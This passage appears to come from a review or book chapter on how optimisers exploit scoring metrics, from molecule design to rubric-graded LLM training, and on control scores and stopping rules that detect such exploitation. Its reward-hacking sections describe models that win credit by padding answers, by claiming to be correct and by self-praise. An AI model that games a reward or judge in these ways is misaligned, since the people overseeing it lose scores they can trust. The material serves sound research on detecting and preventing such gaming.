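A weighted sum, such as the mean, lets a gain in any sub-score offset a loss in another at a fixed rate. Under the mean, a molecule with perfect scores on the first two sub-scores and only 0.1 on the third ties with the sound molecule. The summed translation metrics described earlier held up fairly well under optimisation, but summing does not guarantee this.

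If the sub-scores are multiplied, a very low one sharply reduces the total, and a single zero makes the total zero. High sub-scores can still make up for a moderately low one. A molecule with 0.95 on the first two sub-scores outscores the sound one as long as its third is above 0.38. Some developers use the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n sub-scores, which puts the total back on the original scale without changing the ranking.

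The minimum picks the sound molecule in both comparisons because a high sub-score can't make up for a low one. But improving any sub-score other than the lowest doesn't raise the overall score, so the search has less to guide it. A single sub-score that is wrongly low is also enough to reject a good output, and 0.5 has to mean roughly the same quality on every scale. *MetaRubric* (2026), a method for training against an LLM judge's checklist, takes the minimum only within each item, scoring it by the lowest of three assessments, and then adds up the item scores.

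No rule for combining sub-scores helps when an empty output can avoid every low sub-score. Tiwari and colleagues' policy exploited Qwen's minimum rule this way.

The result of a hard gate depends on where the developer sets the threshold. The molecule with the milder flaw passes and wins at a threshold of 0.4, but both flawed molecules fail at 0.6. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a gate with some tolerance. Developers label each criterion as essential or additional, and an answer gets no reward if it fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. A second gate removes the reward from answers with faults such as repetition loops. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains AI agents to act safely, confines the penalty for breaking a strict rule to one dimension of the score, so strong results on the other dimensions can make up for it.

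Strict gates can also stall a search. If every candidate fails, they all score zero, and a policy trained with GRPO learns nothing.

A sub-score can be treated as a constraint, which the search must satisfy but does not try to maximise. This suits properties that need no improvement past a threshold, such as weight under a limit. The search will tend to stop just within the limit, so errors in that sub-score matter most there.

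A Pareto front compares outputs without combining their sub-scores. An output is on the front if no other output scores at least as well on every sub-score and better on at least one. People can see the trade-offs before they choose, but an output that scores higher than all others on one sub-score by exploiting it always stays on the front. The front also grows quickly with the number of sub-scores. Among 1,000 random candidates with independent sub-scores, it contains on average about 7 with two sub-scores, 29 with three and 157 with five.

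### Weights and penalties

Two of these problems appear in Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a page of advice for users of AlphaEvolve, Google's system for evolving programs with language models. If the total is w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + w₃S₃ and S₂ is easy to raise, the search may raise S₂ and do little to improve the other two. Google Cloud recommends lowering the weight of S₂ and warns that finding good weights may take two or three trial runs. It also suggests simulating a few scoring outcomes beforehand, like those in the table above.

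The other problem arises when developers enforce a constraint by subtracting a penalty, so that the total is the score minus w times the penalty. The total is then a weighted sum again, and the search may find solutions that raise it by breaking the constraint. The recommended fix is to increase w substantially and, if that fails, to state in the task description that such solutions are invalid whatever they score.

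Both remedies have limits. If breaking a constraint can add 0.4 to the score and incurs a penalty of 0.1, w has to exceed 4, but nobody knows the largest possible gain until the search finds it. When a program can check the constraint exactly, rejecting any output that breaks it is safer. If S₂ has no upper limit, a smaller weight only means that the search has to push S₂ further, whereas capping S₂ limits how much it can contribute.

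Google Cloud also lists checks against faults in the scoring code, most of which can serve as hard gates:

- Reject programs that use forbidden operations or change code outside the part they are allowed to edit.
- Run each program twice on the same input and compare the outputs.
- Treat a program that finishes in microseconds as one that has probably memorised the answer.
- Keep the scoring code in a file that the model cannot see, and test the winners on held-out data.

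The page reports no experiments, but the ban on forbidden operations would probably have stopped the candidate that deleted the answer files.

Equal weights do not give sub-scores equal influence either. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies judges that output a confidence score for whether an answer meets each criterion. It defines a criterion's gain as the average score of answers that meet it minus the average score of answers that do not. When the scores are summed, a criterion's effective weight is its assigned weight times its gain. With the language model Mistral-7B as the judge, gains averaged 22 with a standard deviation of about 9. At equal assigned weights, a criterion with a gain one standard deviation above average therefore counted about two and a half times as much as one with a gain one standard deviation below.

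Fan and colleagues used the true labels to rescale the scores so that all the gains were equal, but this made the rankings worse. The share of answer groups that the judge ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3 to 70.3 per cent on one dataset and from 14.9 to 12.4 per cent on another, partly because dividing by a small gain magnifies the noise in a criterion that the judge can hardly assess. Clipping worked better. It keeps each score between a typical low and a typical high value for the group, which limits how far any one criterion can separate two answers.

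### Molecules that chemists cannot make

Chemists have good measurements of what happens when a metric leaves out a sub-score and what adding it achieves. In *The Synthesizability of Molecules Proposed by Generative Models*, Gao and Coley (2020) tested how many computer-designed molecules chemists could plausibly make. They used ASKCOS, a program that works backwards from a molecule through known kinds of reaction to chemicals on sale for at most $100 per gram. They counted a molecule as synthesisable if ASKCOS found a route of up to nine steps within a minute.

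ASKCOS's results on existing collections were about what a chemist would expect. It found routes for 89.8 per cent of a sample from MOSES, a set of small molecules with problematic structures removed, and 68.3 per cent of a sample from ChEMBL, a database of biologically active compounds. For GDB17, a computer-generated list of possible structures, the figure was only 3.5 per cent.

Models that only imitated a collection of molecules produced synthesisable ones in about the same proportion as the collection, but optimisation lowered that proportion. Gao and Coley ran three optimisers, two of them genetic algorithms, on 14 objectives from *GuacaMol* (2018), a benchmark for molecule design, and checked the top 100 molecules for each objective. On the hard objectives, where methods differ in performance, only 30.2 per cent of the molecules were synthesisable when the search started from ChEMBL,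 and only 32.7 per cent when it started from MOSES. For several objectives, few or none of the top 100 were synthesisable, especially with the genetic algorithms.

The natural solution would be to put ASKCOS into the fitness function, but a genetic algorithm may need hundreds of thousands of scores. At a minute each, 500,000 scores would take nearly a year on one machine. Gao and Coley therefore used two quick heuristics in which a higher value x means a harder molecule. SA_Score penalises molecules with rare fragments, and SCScore is a neural network trained on published reactions. They converted the heuristic into a multiplier between 0 and 1, using either an S-shaped curve or this formula:

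multiplier = 1 if x < μ, and exp(−(x − μ)² / 2σ) if x ≥ μ

Here μ is the point at which the penalty starts, and σ controls how gradually it increases. A molecule that is already easy enough to synthesise gains nothing from becoming simpler. The new score is the original objective times the multiplier, so it is a product of two sub-scores. The table gives the share of the top 100 molecules that were synthesisable when the search started from ChEMBL.

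| Objectives | Original score | Multiplied by SA_Score term | Multiplied by SCScore term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 60.1% | 91.0% | 77.9% |
| Hard | 30.2% | 80.2% | 55.4% |

These searches did not use ASKCOS, so the improvement is more than a higher score on the heuristic itself. The gap between the heuristics was also predictable from the existing collections. Given one synthesisable and one unsynthesisable molecule from those collections, SA_Score would rank them correctly 87 per cent of the time and SCScore 61 per cent. Counting the characters in a molecule's SMILES string, a standard text encoding of its structure, achieves 69 per cent.

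With the extra sub-score as a multiplier, the top molecule usually did worse on the original objective, by more than 0.2 on some tasks, which is a large difference on a scale from 0 to 1. Gao and Coley argue that a computed score is worthless if nobody can make the molecule and test it. It is fairer to compare the best synthesisable molecule from each search, and on some tasks that molecule was better when the search used the multiplier. They suggest searching without the multiplier first and discarding any molecule for which ASKCOS cannot find a synthesis route. If the best remaining molecule is worse than the best discarded one, the chemist can repeat the search with the SA_Score multiplier.

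ASKCOS can miss a workable route or return one that would fail in the laboratory, and its results depend on the price limit. The comparison between searches is therefore more reliable than the exact percentages, because all the searches were tested the same way.

### What a docking score rewards

A docking program predicts how strongly a molecule will bind to a protein by fitting it into a pocket on the protein's surface. In *Directly Optimizing for Synthesizability in Generative Molecular Design using Retrosynthesis Models*, Guo and Schwaller (2024) first optimised this score alone, with the enzyme ClpP as the target. The best-scoring molecules were heavy and greasy, with a lot of carbon. Such molecules tend to bind to many different proteins and dissolve poorly, so they make poor drugs. They also scored low on QED, a standard measure of drug-likeness.

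Four earlier methods had similar trouble on the same target. The top molecules from each method had an average QED between 0.22 and 0.45. AiZynthFinder, a route-planning program, could not find a way to make any of the top 100 molecules from one of the four, a genetic algorithm.

Guo and Schwaller then used the geometric mean of four sub-scores: docking, QED, SA_Score and whether AiZynthFinder found a route. Average QED rose to between 0.67 and 0.79, depending on the version of their model, and 82 to 91 per cent of the good binders had a route. A simpler version with only docking and AiZynthFinder also produced mostly makeable molecules, but QED was between 0.36 and 0.52. The best molecules were full of carbon rings, and Guo and Schwaller think the search was probably still exploiting the docking program. Multiplying sub-scores protects only against flaws that lower at least one of them,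 and neither docking nor AiZynthFinder measured greasiness.

The stricter score made the search harder. With 1,000 molecules scored per run, the search found 4 to 7 distinct good binders on average, compared with 24 to 49 using the simpler score. The evidence is also less independent than Gao and Coley's, because the four-part search optimised the same measures that Guo and Schwaller used to judge the results.

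### A flaw that five measures miss

Adding sub-scores does not help if they all miss the same flaw. In 2019 Renz and colleagues showed this with AddCarbon, a deliberately trivial molecule generator. It takes a molecule from the training set, inserts one carbon atom at a random position in its SMILES string, and outputs the result if it is valid and new. GuacaMol rates such generators on five measures. The table compares AddCarbon with an LSTM, a neural network that writes molecules one character at a time. The figures come from Hunter Heidenreich's *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation*, a summary of the study.

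| Measure | What it checks | AddCarbon | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | The structure is chemically possible | 1.000 | 0.959 |
| Uniqueness | The generator does not repeat itself | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Novelty | The molecule is not in the training set | 1.000 | 0.912 |
| KL divergence | Chemical properties are distributed as in the training set | 0.982 | 0.991 |
| Fréchet ChemNet Distance (FCD) | A neural network's representations of the molecules match those of the training set | 0.871 | 0.913 |

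Combining the sub-scores by mean, product or minimum would not expose AddCarbon. It beats the LSTM on the mean (0.970 to 0.955) and the product (0.854 to 0.791), and it ranks second of the seven generators on the minimum, behind the LSTM.

The weak point is novelty, which *Compressed graph representation for scalable molecular graph generation* defines as the share of valid molecules that are absent from the training set. Adding one atom to a training molecule is enough to make it count as novel. Molecules drawn straight from the training set score 0 for novelty and 0.929 for FCD. Adding the atom raises novelty to a perfect score and lowers FCD by 0.058. A sub-score for how closely each molecule resembles its nearest neighbour in the training set would expose these near-copies.

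Chemists still use these measures. *Higher-Order Molecular Grammars for Generative and Foundation Models in Chemistry* (2026) compares new generators on them, and the best has an FCD score of 84.4 out of 100, below AddCarbon's 87.1. The new generators may be far more useful than AddCarbon, but the five measures alone cannot show that.

### Rubrics for LLM judges

For open-ended questions, developers often give an LLM judge a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. The judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and a program adds up the results. The criteria for a medical question might be that the answer recommends urgent care, names the likely cause and mentions side effects. A rubric should make some exploits harder than a single overall grade does, since an answer consisting only of "Thought process:" meets none of those criteria.

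Early results favoured rubrics. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) reported relative gains of up to 31 per cent on HealthBench over training on overall ratings (cited in Qin, Xie and colleagues, *ImpossibleRubrics*, 2026). The gain was 7 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. HealthBench also grades answers with rubrics, so the larger gain may partly reflect the model's practice at satisfying them.

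Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separate mistakes by the judge from gaps in the rubric. To measure the mistakes, they had three stronger judges check the criteria for which a model had newly gained credit. When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge on medical questions, the share of these criteria that all three rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent during training. With a stronger training judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent.

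The mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. The judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for something the answer had not stated, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. *OPD Before RL* (2026) found that answers could also earn credit merely by claiming to be correct. When a judge regraded a set of answers with instructions to ignore such claims and to quote supporting text, the average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

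A better judge cannot correct for what the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues compared a model trained with the stronger judge against the original model. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of medical questions, but the same judges without the rubric preferred the original on 78.4 per cent. On seven-point scales, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher than the original on completeness, but 0.85 lower on factual correctness, 1.10 lower on relevance and 2.91 lower on conciseness. About 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight was for including something, and less than 9 per cent depended on the content being true or on leaving something out.

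Rubrics written by language models can also contain plain errors. Qin and colleagues tested this on questions that the supplied evidence could not answer. One question was how likely ivermectin is to prevent COVID-19, although the documents reported no prevention trials. One criterion in the generated rubric gave full marks for "0.0%", on the reasoning that the probability was zero because there were no trials. An answer written to satisfy the rubric scored 100 out of 100, and an honest answer scored 36.

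Across 150 such questions, attacks of this kind succeeded against 8 to 26 per cent of the rubrics, depending on the model that wrote them. On a harder set of 45, the best generator's rubrics failed 36 per cent of the time, while rubrics written to match the evidence never failed. These rates depend heavily on the model that judges whether an answer is dishonest. For one generator, changing only the judging model's configuration raised the rate from 33 to 76 per cent.

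### Whether to add up the criteria

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) has the most direct comparison of an itemised score with an overall grade. The paper trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions and varied how the reward combined the criteria. It measured coverage, which is the score on HealthBench's question-specific criteria, and appropriateness, which is the score on criteria that doctors had agreed on and that were not used in training.

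| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of separate criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same criteria in groups, with credit only if a whole group holds | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, with one overall score from the judge | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups, each with a condition that cancels its credit | 35.0 | 36.8 |

With the weighted sum, the model learned to collect easy points. Given the prompt "My baby has a fever", it wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria, one of which was not to bury the referral in a long text. Halving the length limit hardly helped, and changing the weights did not help at all.

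An overall score was therefore harder to exploit than an itemised sum, but the judge that gave it had read the full list of criteria. The experiment did not test a reward from a judge with no list. Together with the earlier gains over plain ratings, this suggests that a rubric helps by telling the judge what to look for, and that much of the danger comes from adding up separate verdicts. The evidence for this is strongest in medicine and dialogue. In science, changing only how the criteria were combined recovered at most 3.2 points of an 11-point loss. In writing, the weighted sum did no harm, and appropriateness rose by 16 points.

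Even the best medical reward left the model well below its starting level on appropriateness. Within each group of criteria, one failure cancels all the credit, as in a product, but the reward adds the groups together, so extra material can still raise the score. Putting all the criteria into one group removes that incentive, but then, in about two thirds of the groups of answers used in training, every answer received the same reward, which gave the model little to learn from.

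Other researchers keep the sum and change what goes into it. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty criteria before training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria at each step, so that the model never trains on the same rubric twice. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) adjusts each criterion's score according to the other criteria it depends on.

A developer can detect a bad incentive before training by editing ordinary answers and scoring them again. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports this test on 300 medical cases. Under the weighted sum, naming an item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, no more than the change of about 1 point from rewording an answer without changing its meaning. When the same criteria were grouped, naming an item no longer raised the reward.

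## Control scores and deciding when to stop

Editing ordinary answers can expose a bad incentive before training, but the optimiser may later produce outputs that nobody thought to test. A control score, which is not available to the optimiser, helps to detect exploitation of the metric during the run. At regular intervals, the practitioner scores a fresh sample of outputs with both the metric and the control and plots the two averages on one graph. If both rise, the outputs are probably improving. If the metric keeps rising while the control levels off or falls, the optimiser may have started to exploit the metric.

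However, two imperfect measurements can also drift apart without any exploitation. Chemists have had a useful dispute about exactly this.

### Three classifiers for one property

In the 2019 study that introduced AddCarbon, Renz and colleagues also ran an experiment on optimisation. They took three sets of molecules from ChEMBL, one for each of the proteins JAK2, EGFR and DRD2, with each molecule labelled active or inactive against that protein. They split each set at random into two halves with the same proportion of active molecules, and trained three classifiers to predict activity. Each classifier was a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote, and its score for a molecule was the share of trees that voted "active".

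- The optimisation score came from a classifier trained on the first half. Only this score guided the search.
- The model control score came from a classifier trained on the same half with a different random seed.
- The data control score came from a classifier trained on the other half.

A molecule with a high optimisation score and a low model control score scored well because of chance events in one training run. If only the data control score is low, the molecule probably scored well because of peculiarities in the first half of the data.

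Renz and colleagues ran three generators ten times each on every target, for a total of 90 runs. The first was a genetic algorithm, and the second was an LSTM repeatedly fine-tuned on its own best molecules. The third was a particle swarm, which moves many points through a numerical map of possible molecules and uses the best locations found so far to guide them.

According to Hunter Heidenreich's summary, the optimisation score rose faster than both control scores for every target and generator. The data control score lagged more than the model control score, and it sometimes stayed flat or fell while the optimisation score rose. The molecules also came to resemble the first half of the data more than the second. Renz and colleagues concluded that the generators were exploiting biases in the classifier and advised stopping optimisation when the control scores stop rising.

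### The missing baseline

The conclusion assumes that the three classifiers would have agreed about high-scoring molecules if no optimiser had been involved. Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022) tested that assumption in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*. They set aside a tenth of each dataset, trained the classifiers on the two halves of the rest, and scored the held-out molecules. Few of these had high scores, so they enlarged the sample tenfold with close analogues, made by varying the groups attached to certain carbon rings. The analogues had no activity labels, but comparing classifiers doesn't require any.

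The classifiers disagreed even before optimisation. Molecules with higher optimisation scores had larger gaps between that score and the data control score, and among the highest scorers the gap averaged about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. On EGFR, the best unoptimised molecules had optimisation scores between 0.5 and 0.6 but data control scores below 0.2. A search that only found more molecules like these would produce a wide gap without exploiting anything new. The datasets were small. The EGFR set has 842 molecules, only 40 of them active, so each classifier learned from about 18 active molecules.

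This is the regressional effect described earlier, since a high score partly reflects one classifier's errors and the other classifier has different ones.

Langevin and colleagues then checked whether the search had widened the gap beyond this baseline. They divided the range of optimisation scores into 25 bins and recorded the control scores of the untouched molecules in each bin. For every molecule that a generator produced, they drew ten control scores at random from the matching bin. An interval containing 95 per cent of the draws showed the control scores to expect if optimised molecules behaved like untouched ones with similar optimisation scores. The control scores in the runs never fell below this interval. For EGFR and DRD2, the top-scoring untouched molecules also resembled the first half of the data, which explains why the optimised molecules did.

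They also built two tasks on which the classifiers agreed from the start. For the enzyme ALDH1, they paired similar molecules and put one from each pair in each half of the data. For JAK2, they used 200 trees instead of 100 and required at least three molecules at the end of every branch, which makes it harder for a tree to memorise a single molecule. The same three generators then produced no major gap between the scores.

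### What the reply leaves open

The reply shows convincingly that a gap alone is not evidence of exploitation. It is weaker evidence that no exploitation took place, and Langevin and colleagues acknowledge that the generators may still have exploited biases.

Their interval is a lenient test because it covers 95 per cent of individual scores, but they compared it with averages over many molecules, which vary much less. An average could fall well below its expected value and still lie inside the interval. Untouched molecules also give no baseline for the gap at scores that none of them reaches, which on EGFR means scores above about 0.6.

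The two new tasks differed from the earlier ones in more than how well the classifiers agreed. Langevin and colleagues started the generators from the held-out molecules, while Renz and colleagues had started from a random sample of ChEMBL, so the starting point may account for part of the improvement. On ALDH1, the pairing also made the two halves of the data nearly alike. Classifiers trained on such similar data tend to share errors, and a control score that shares the metric's errors would rise with it even when the molecules are bad.

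On both tasks the control scores kept pace with the optimised score, but the LSTM still produced molecules that a chemist would reject, with repeated nitrogen-rich rings and long chains containing sulphur–sulphur bonds. Langevin and colleagues treat poor chemistry as a separate problem from the gap between scores, but someone who wants a usable drug needs more than a good control score.

Whether to stop depends on which explanation is right. If the gap is only the baseline disagreement, quality may still be rising and stopping early could give up real improvement, so the remedy is better data or a better classifier. If the search has moved into a region where the classifier is wrong, continuing is at best a waste.

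Later work has not settled which explanation is right. In *Molecular Assays Simulator to Unravel Predictors Hacking in Goal-Directed Molecular Generations*, Gendreau, Turk and colleagues (2023) used a neural network to simulate a laboratory that gives every molecule a "true" activity. They trained predictors on a small sample, optimised molecules against those predictors and looked up the true activities. Many of the selected molecules were false positives, even when the predictors had excellent validation results. Picking the top scorers from a set of molecules that had not been optimised would also produce false positives, so this finding fits both explanations.

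Medina and Janet (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware reinforcement learning for chemical language models*, give some support to Renz and colleagues' position. They either added the predictor's uncertainty to the score or reduced the influence of uncertain molecules on training, and the share of predicted hits that were real rose from 0.5 to 0.75. This suggests that errors depend on the region a search moves into, as well as on how noisy the classifier is on familiar molecules. But in one of their three test settings, they had created this dependence themselves by adding noise that grew with distance from the training data.

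*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines the same question for models that handle both text and images, namely whether training creates the hacking or merely fails to remove what the starting model already did. A stricter check rejected a larger share of the answers whose reward had risen during training than of answers in general. The paper presents this as evidence that training reinforces bad behaviour. Langevin and colleagues' objection also applies here, because choosing answers whose reward rose also selects for scoring errors. A fair baseline would take pairs of answers from the starting model and measure how often the stricter check rejects the higher-scoring answer in each pair.

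### Measuring the gap first

Practitioners should measure the gap between the metric and the control on unoptimised outputs before the run. A few hundred outputs from the starting model are enough for a first estimate, though few will have high scores. The practitioner scores each output with the metric and the control, sorts the outputs into bins by metric score, and averages the control scores in each bin. During the run, the practitioner assigns each new output the average control score of its bin. The mean of these assigned scores is the control score to expect if the relationship between the metric and the control hasn't changed. An actual mean control score well below that is a warning. If new outputs score higher on the metric than any unoptimised output did, they have no baseline and need closer attention for that reason alone.

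The table shows an invented run. At each check, the practitioner applies the control to 100 outputs. Individual control scores have a standard deviation of 0.20, so the standard error of each average is 0.02.

| Step | Metric | Control | Control expected from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| 200 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| 300 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
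| 400 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 500 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 600 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| 700 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 800 | 0.94 | 0.57 | no baseline |

If the rule is to stop the first time the control score falls, the run ends at step 300 and the practitioner keeps the model from step 200, which has a control score of 0.60. This is a false alarm, because the score at step 300 was low by chance and would have gone on to reach 0.67. False alarms like this are common. Up to step 500, the control score rises by an average of 0.034 per check. If it rose steadily at that rate, noise would make it appear to fall at any one check about 11 per cent of the time, and at least once in five checks in about half of all runs.

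A limit on the gap does no better. A rule that stops the run when the metric exceeds the control by more than 0.10 also ends it at step 300. With a normal reading there, the rule would have stopped the run at step 400, where the gap is 0.11, even though the control is slightly above its expected value at that step. At step 500 the gap is 0.14, which is still less than the 0.15 the baseline predicts.

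A better rule allows for noise. The difference between two averages has a standard error of 0.02 × √2, or 0.028. The practitioner stops when the control score is more than two standard errors (0.057) below its best earlier value at two checks in a row, then restores the best checkpoint. The fall of 0.03 at step 300 is too small to count. At steps 700 and 800 the control score is 0.07 and 0.10 below its best, so the practitioner ends the run at step 800 and restores the model from step 500. Comparison with the baseline also shows a problem at step 700, where the control score is 0.10 below its expected value.

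This rule wastes 300 steps of computing, but that is usually better than losing the improvement between steps 200 and 500. Scoring answers to the same prompts at every check would reduce the noise. The rule never stops the run if the control score levels off without falling, so it also needs a limit, such as five checks without a new best value.

### Stopping real training runs

*Rubric Dropout* provides an example of a control score. A cheap LLM judge supplied the reward, and every 20 steps both it and a stronger judge from another developer graded the same answers to a separate set of questions. The stronger judge costs about 20 times as much, so the team could afford it for periodic checks but not for every training answer. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72 per cent.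 On science questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 67.5 per cent near step 200 and had fallen by about 22 points by step 600. The paper's proposed method, which leaves out random grading criteria, reduced that decline, but the score still ended near 53 per cent, so stopping near the peak would have preserved more of it.

*Rubric Dropout* deliberately avoids interpreting the size of the gap between the training and control scores. It argues that a judge with a fixed bias shifts its curve up or down by a constant, which cannot make the control score fall while the training score rises. The argument is sound for a fixed bias, but Langevin and colleagues' classifiers disagreed more as scores rose, so the gap can also widen without the optimiser exploiting the metric. A fall in the control score is stronger evidence of exploitation, although it could still mislead if the control's errors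 change with the model's style, as *Rubric Dropout* acknowledges.

Mahmoud and colleagues found much the same with a panel of three judges from different developers. In all four of their main runs, the training judge's score was highest at or just before the last checkpoint, so it gave no reason to stop earlier. When the training judge was weak, the model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

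They also propose a signal that needs no second judge. The model first writes answers with the rubric in front of it. The researchers then calculate how probable those answers are with and without the rubric:

gap = average of (log p(answer | question) − log p(answer | question, rubric))

The gap is normally negative, because the rubric makes such answers more likely. It moves towards zero as the model learns to answer as if it had seen the rubric. When the gap stops shrinking, training has probably stopped helping. In all four runs, the gap peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, and its correlation with that score was between 0.91 and 0.97. The gap takes little compute to measure, so it is a useful signal for when to bring in a better judge. However, it cannot reveal a fault in the rubric itself, because it measures how far the model has absorbed the rubric.

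Some evidence suggests that stopping training when reward hacking is detected can work better than restraining the optimiser throughout. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used an automatic detector of reward hacking to decide when to stop training a 7-billion-parameter model. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the resulting model did better than one trained with a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from its starting point.

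A stopping point found in one run does not carry over to the next. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied models learning to write code and found that the onset of hacking varies substantially between training recipes and even between repeats of the same recipe. How often a model hacks at the start does not determine when hacking will take over. They therefore predict a distribution of onset steps from a few smaller runs. They used these predictions to choose the order of training tasks, and found orders that let models train for 96.6 per cent longer without hacking.

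### When exploitation begins

Nobody can judge a warning system without knowing when exploitation really started. CHERRL, the environment that Wang and colleagues built for their rubric experiments, provides a reference date by planting a known bias, the bonus of 0.5 for a chosen feature. The score without the bonus serves as the control. Wang and colleagues track two quantities at each training step t:

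- the reward gap G(t), the average total reward minus the average score without the bonus
- shortcut prevalence M(t), the percentage of top-scoring answers that contain the feature according to fixed text-matching rules

Because the bonus is either 0 or 0.5, a gap of 0.10 means a fifth of all answers received it. M(t) shows whether the feature has spread among the answers that training reinforces most. Wang and colleagues average each quantity over five steps and define the onset as the first step at which both averages exceed their thresholds. Any single pair of thresholds would be arbitrary, so they try 12 pairs, with thresholds between 0.08 and 0.12 for G(t) and between 15 and 30 per cent for M(t). They report the most common of the 12 resulting onsets.

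The table gives the onsets, the range over the 12 pairs, and the estimates of a detection agent discussed below. The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good answers and in other answers during the first 60 steps. A value below 1 means the feature was less common in good answers.

| Task and rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Onset | Range | Agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health, reassuring closing | 1.02 | 68 | 68–79 | 75 |
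| Health, particular phrases | 0.91 | 91 | 91–95 | 86 |
| Health, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 460–466 | 454 |
| Instructions, particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 115–161 | 132 |
| Instructions, three-part format | 0.86 | 301 | 301–443 | 383 |
| Instructions, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 478–492 | 482 |

Within each task, the less a feature accompanied good answers, the later the model exploited it, probably because training reinforces a feature along with the good answers that contain it. This pattern comes from only six runs, but the order held when Wang and colleagues changed the size of the bonus. A bigger bonus made exploitation start earlier. For the phrases in health answers, raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the onset from step 133 to step 70.

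No hacking appeared in the other two settings, which rewarded a reassuring tone in instruction-following and a fixed format in health answers. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model wrote such answers too rarely to discover the bonus in the time available. A metric may therefore still be exploitable even if the control score shows no problem after a few hundred steps. Both self-praise runs looked normal for more than 450 steps, but the one on health questions ended with the fall in HealthBench score reported earlier.

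### Finding the onset from training logs

Outside such experiments, nobody can subtract the bias from the score. Wang and colleagues therefore built an agent, a language model with tools, that looks for the onset of exploitation in ordinary training logs. The agent is given the prompts, answers, total scores and rubrics at each step, but not the two judges' separate scores. It samples answers from across the run, guesses what the model is exploiting, counts how often that pattern occurs, and then searches more closely around the step where the pattern starts to spread.

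The better of two versions was off by 20 steps per run on average. Most of the error came from the three-part format, which spread so gradually that the reference onset is uncertain by 142 steps. Four of the six estimates fell within the reference range, and the other two were 5 and 6 steps early. General coding agents given the same logs did worse, with average errors of 33 to 70 steps. A much simpler monitor, which read three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, raised no alarm in three of the six runs, and showing it the scores did not help.

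The agent is better at dating a change than at explaining it, so someone still has to read the answers. One version placed the start of self-praise in health answers at step 459, one step from the reference, but described the exploit as a format template.

There are also two reasons not to treat it as an alarm yet. Wang and colleagues ran it on complete logs after training had finished, so it could compare early answers with late ones, which a monitor running during training cannot do. They also tested it only on the six runs with hacking and not on the two clean runs, so its false-alarm rate is unknown.

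A person can use the same search strategy. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints shows that a pattern has appeared but not when. An early version of the agent compared only these two and put the onset at step 631, but the reference onset was step 116.

### Choosing a control

A control is useful only where its errors differ from the metric's. The options run roughly from the least to the most independent:

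- the same model trained again with a new random seed
- the same kind of model trained on different data
- a different kind of model from another developer
- a measurement that uses information the metric lacks, such as a human reference translation
- a physical test or a direct calculation of the property

Controls that reveal more usually require more resources. Retraining with a new seed needs no extra data, but it reveals only quirks specific to one training run. A data control needs a share of the data that would otherwise train the metric, so the metric becomes weaker. This is a serious loss when there are only 40 active molecules to divide, as in the EGFR set.

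Metrics with different names can share models or data. *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator* (2026) discloses such an overlap. The reward used one machine-learned model to judge whether a crystal would be stable. The benchmark used three, including the one from the reward, and the reward and benchmark took their reference data from the same source. The only check that had played no part in any reward was density functional theory, a slow calculation from quantum mechanics. The translation metrics COMET and UniTE also overlap, because they share a pretrained language model.

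CHERRL shows that a control with the wrong preferences can mislead. A model trained on instructions with a bonus for self-praise scored 23.7 on IFBench, a test of instruction-following, compared with 33.3 for the model trained without the bonus. On Arena-Hard, where an LLM judge compares answers to general questions, the self-praising model scored 10.5 and the clean one 8.5, so anyone who used Arena-Hard as the control would have kept the worse model. Wang and colleagues suspect that the judge happens to favour the style the self-praising model had learned.

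The review *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery* recommends checking optimised molecules with a method that played no part in the reward. For example, a docking program can check molecules designed for high predicted activity, and an independent activity predictor can check molecules designed for docking. The review also advises comparing the results with those for molecules from the unoptimised model, a baseline that the original experiment by Renz and colleagues lacked.

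A practitioner can test a candidate control before relying on it. If a genetic attack on the metric has already produced degenerate outputs, the control should give them low scores. If it also rates them highly, it shares the metric's flaw and will not reveal when the optimiser exploits it. The control should also rank good outputs sensibly, because a measurement that is mostly noise will diverge from any metric, even a sound one.

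### Using the control to choose

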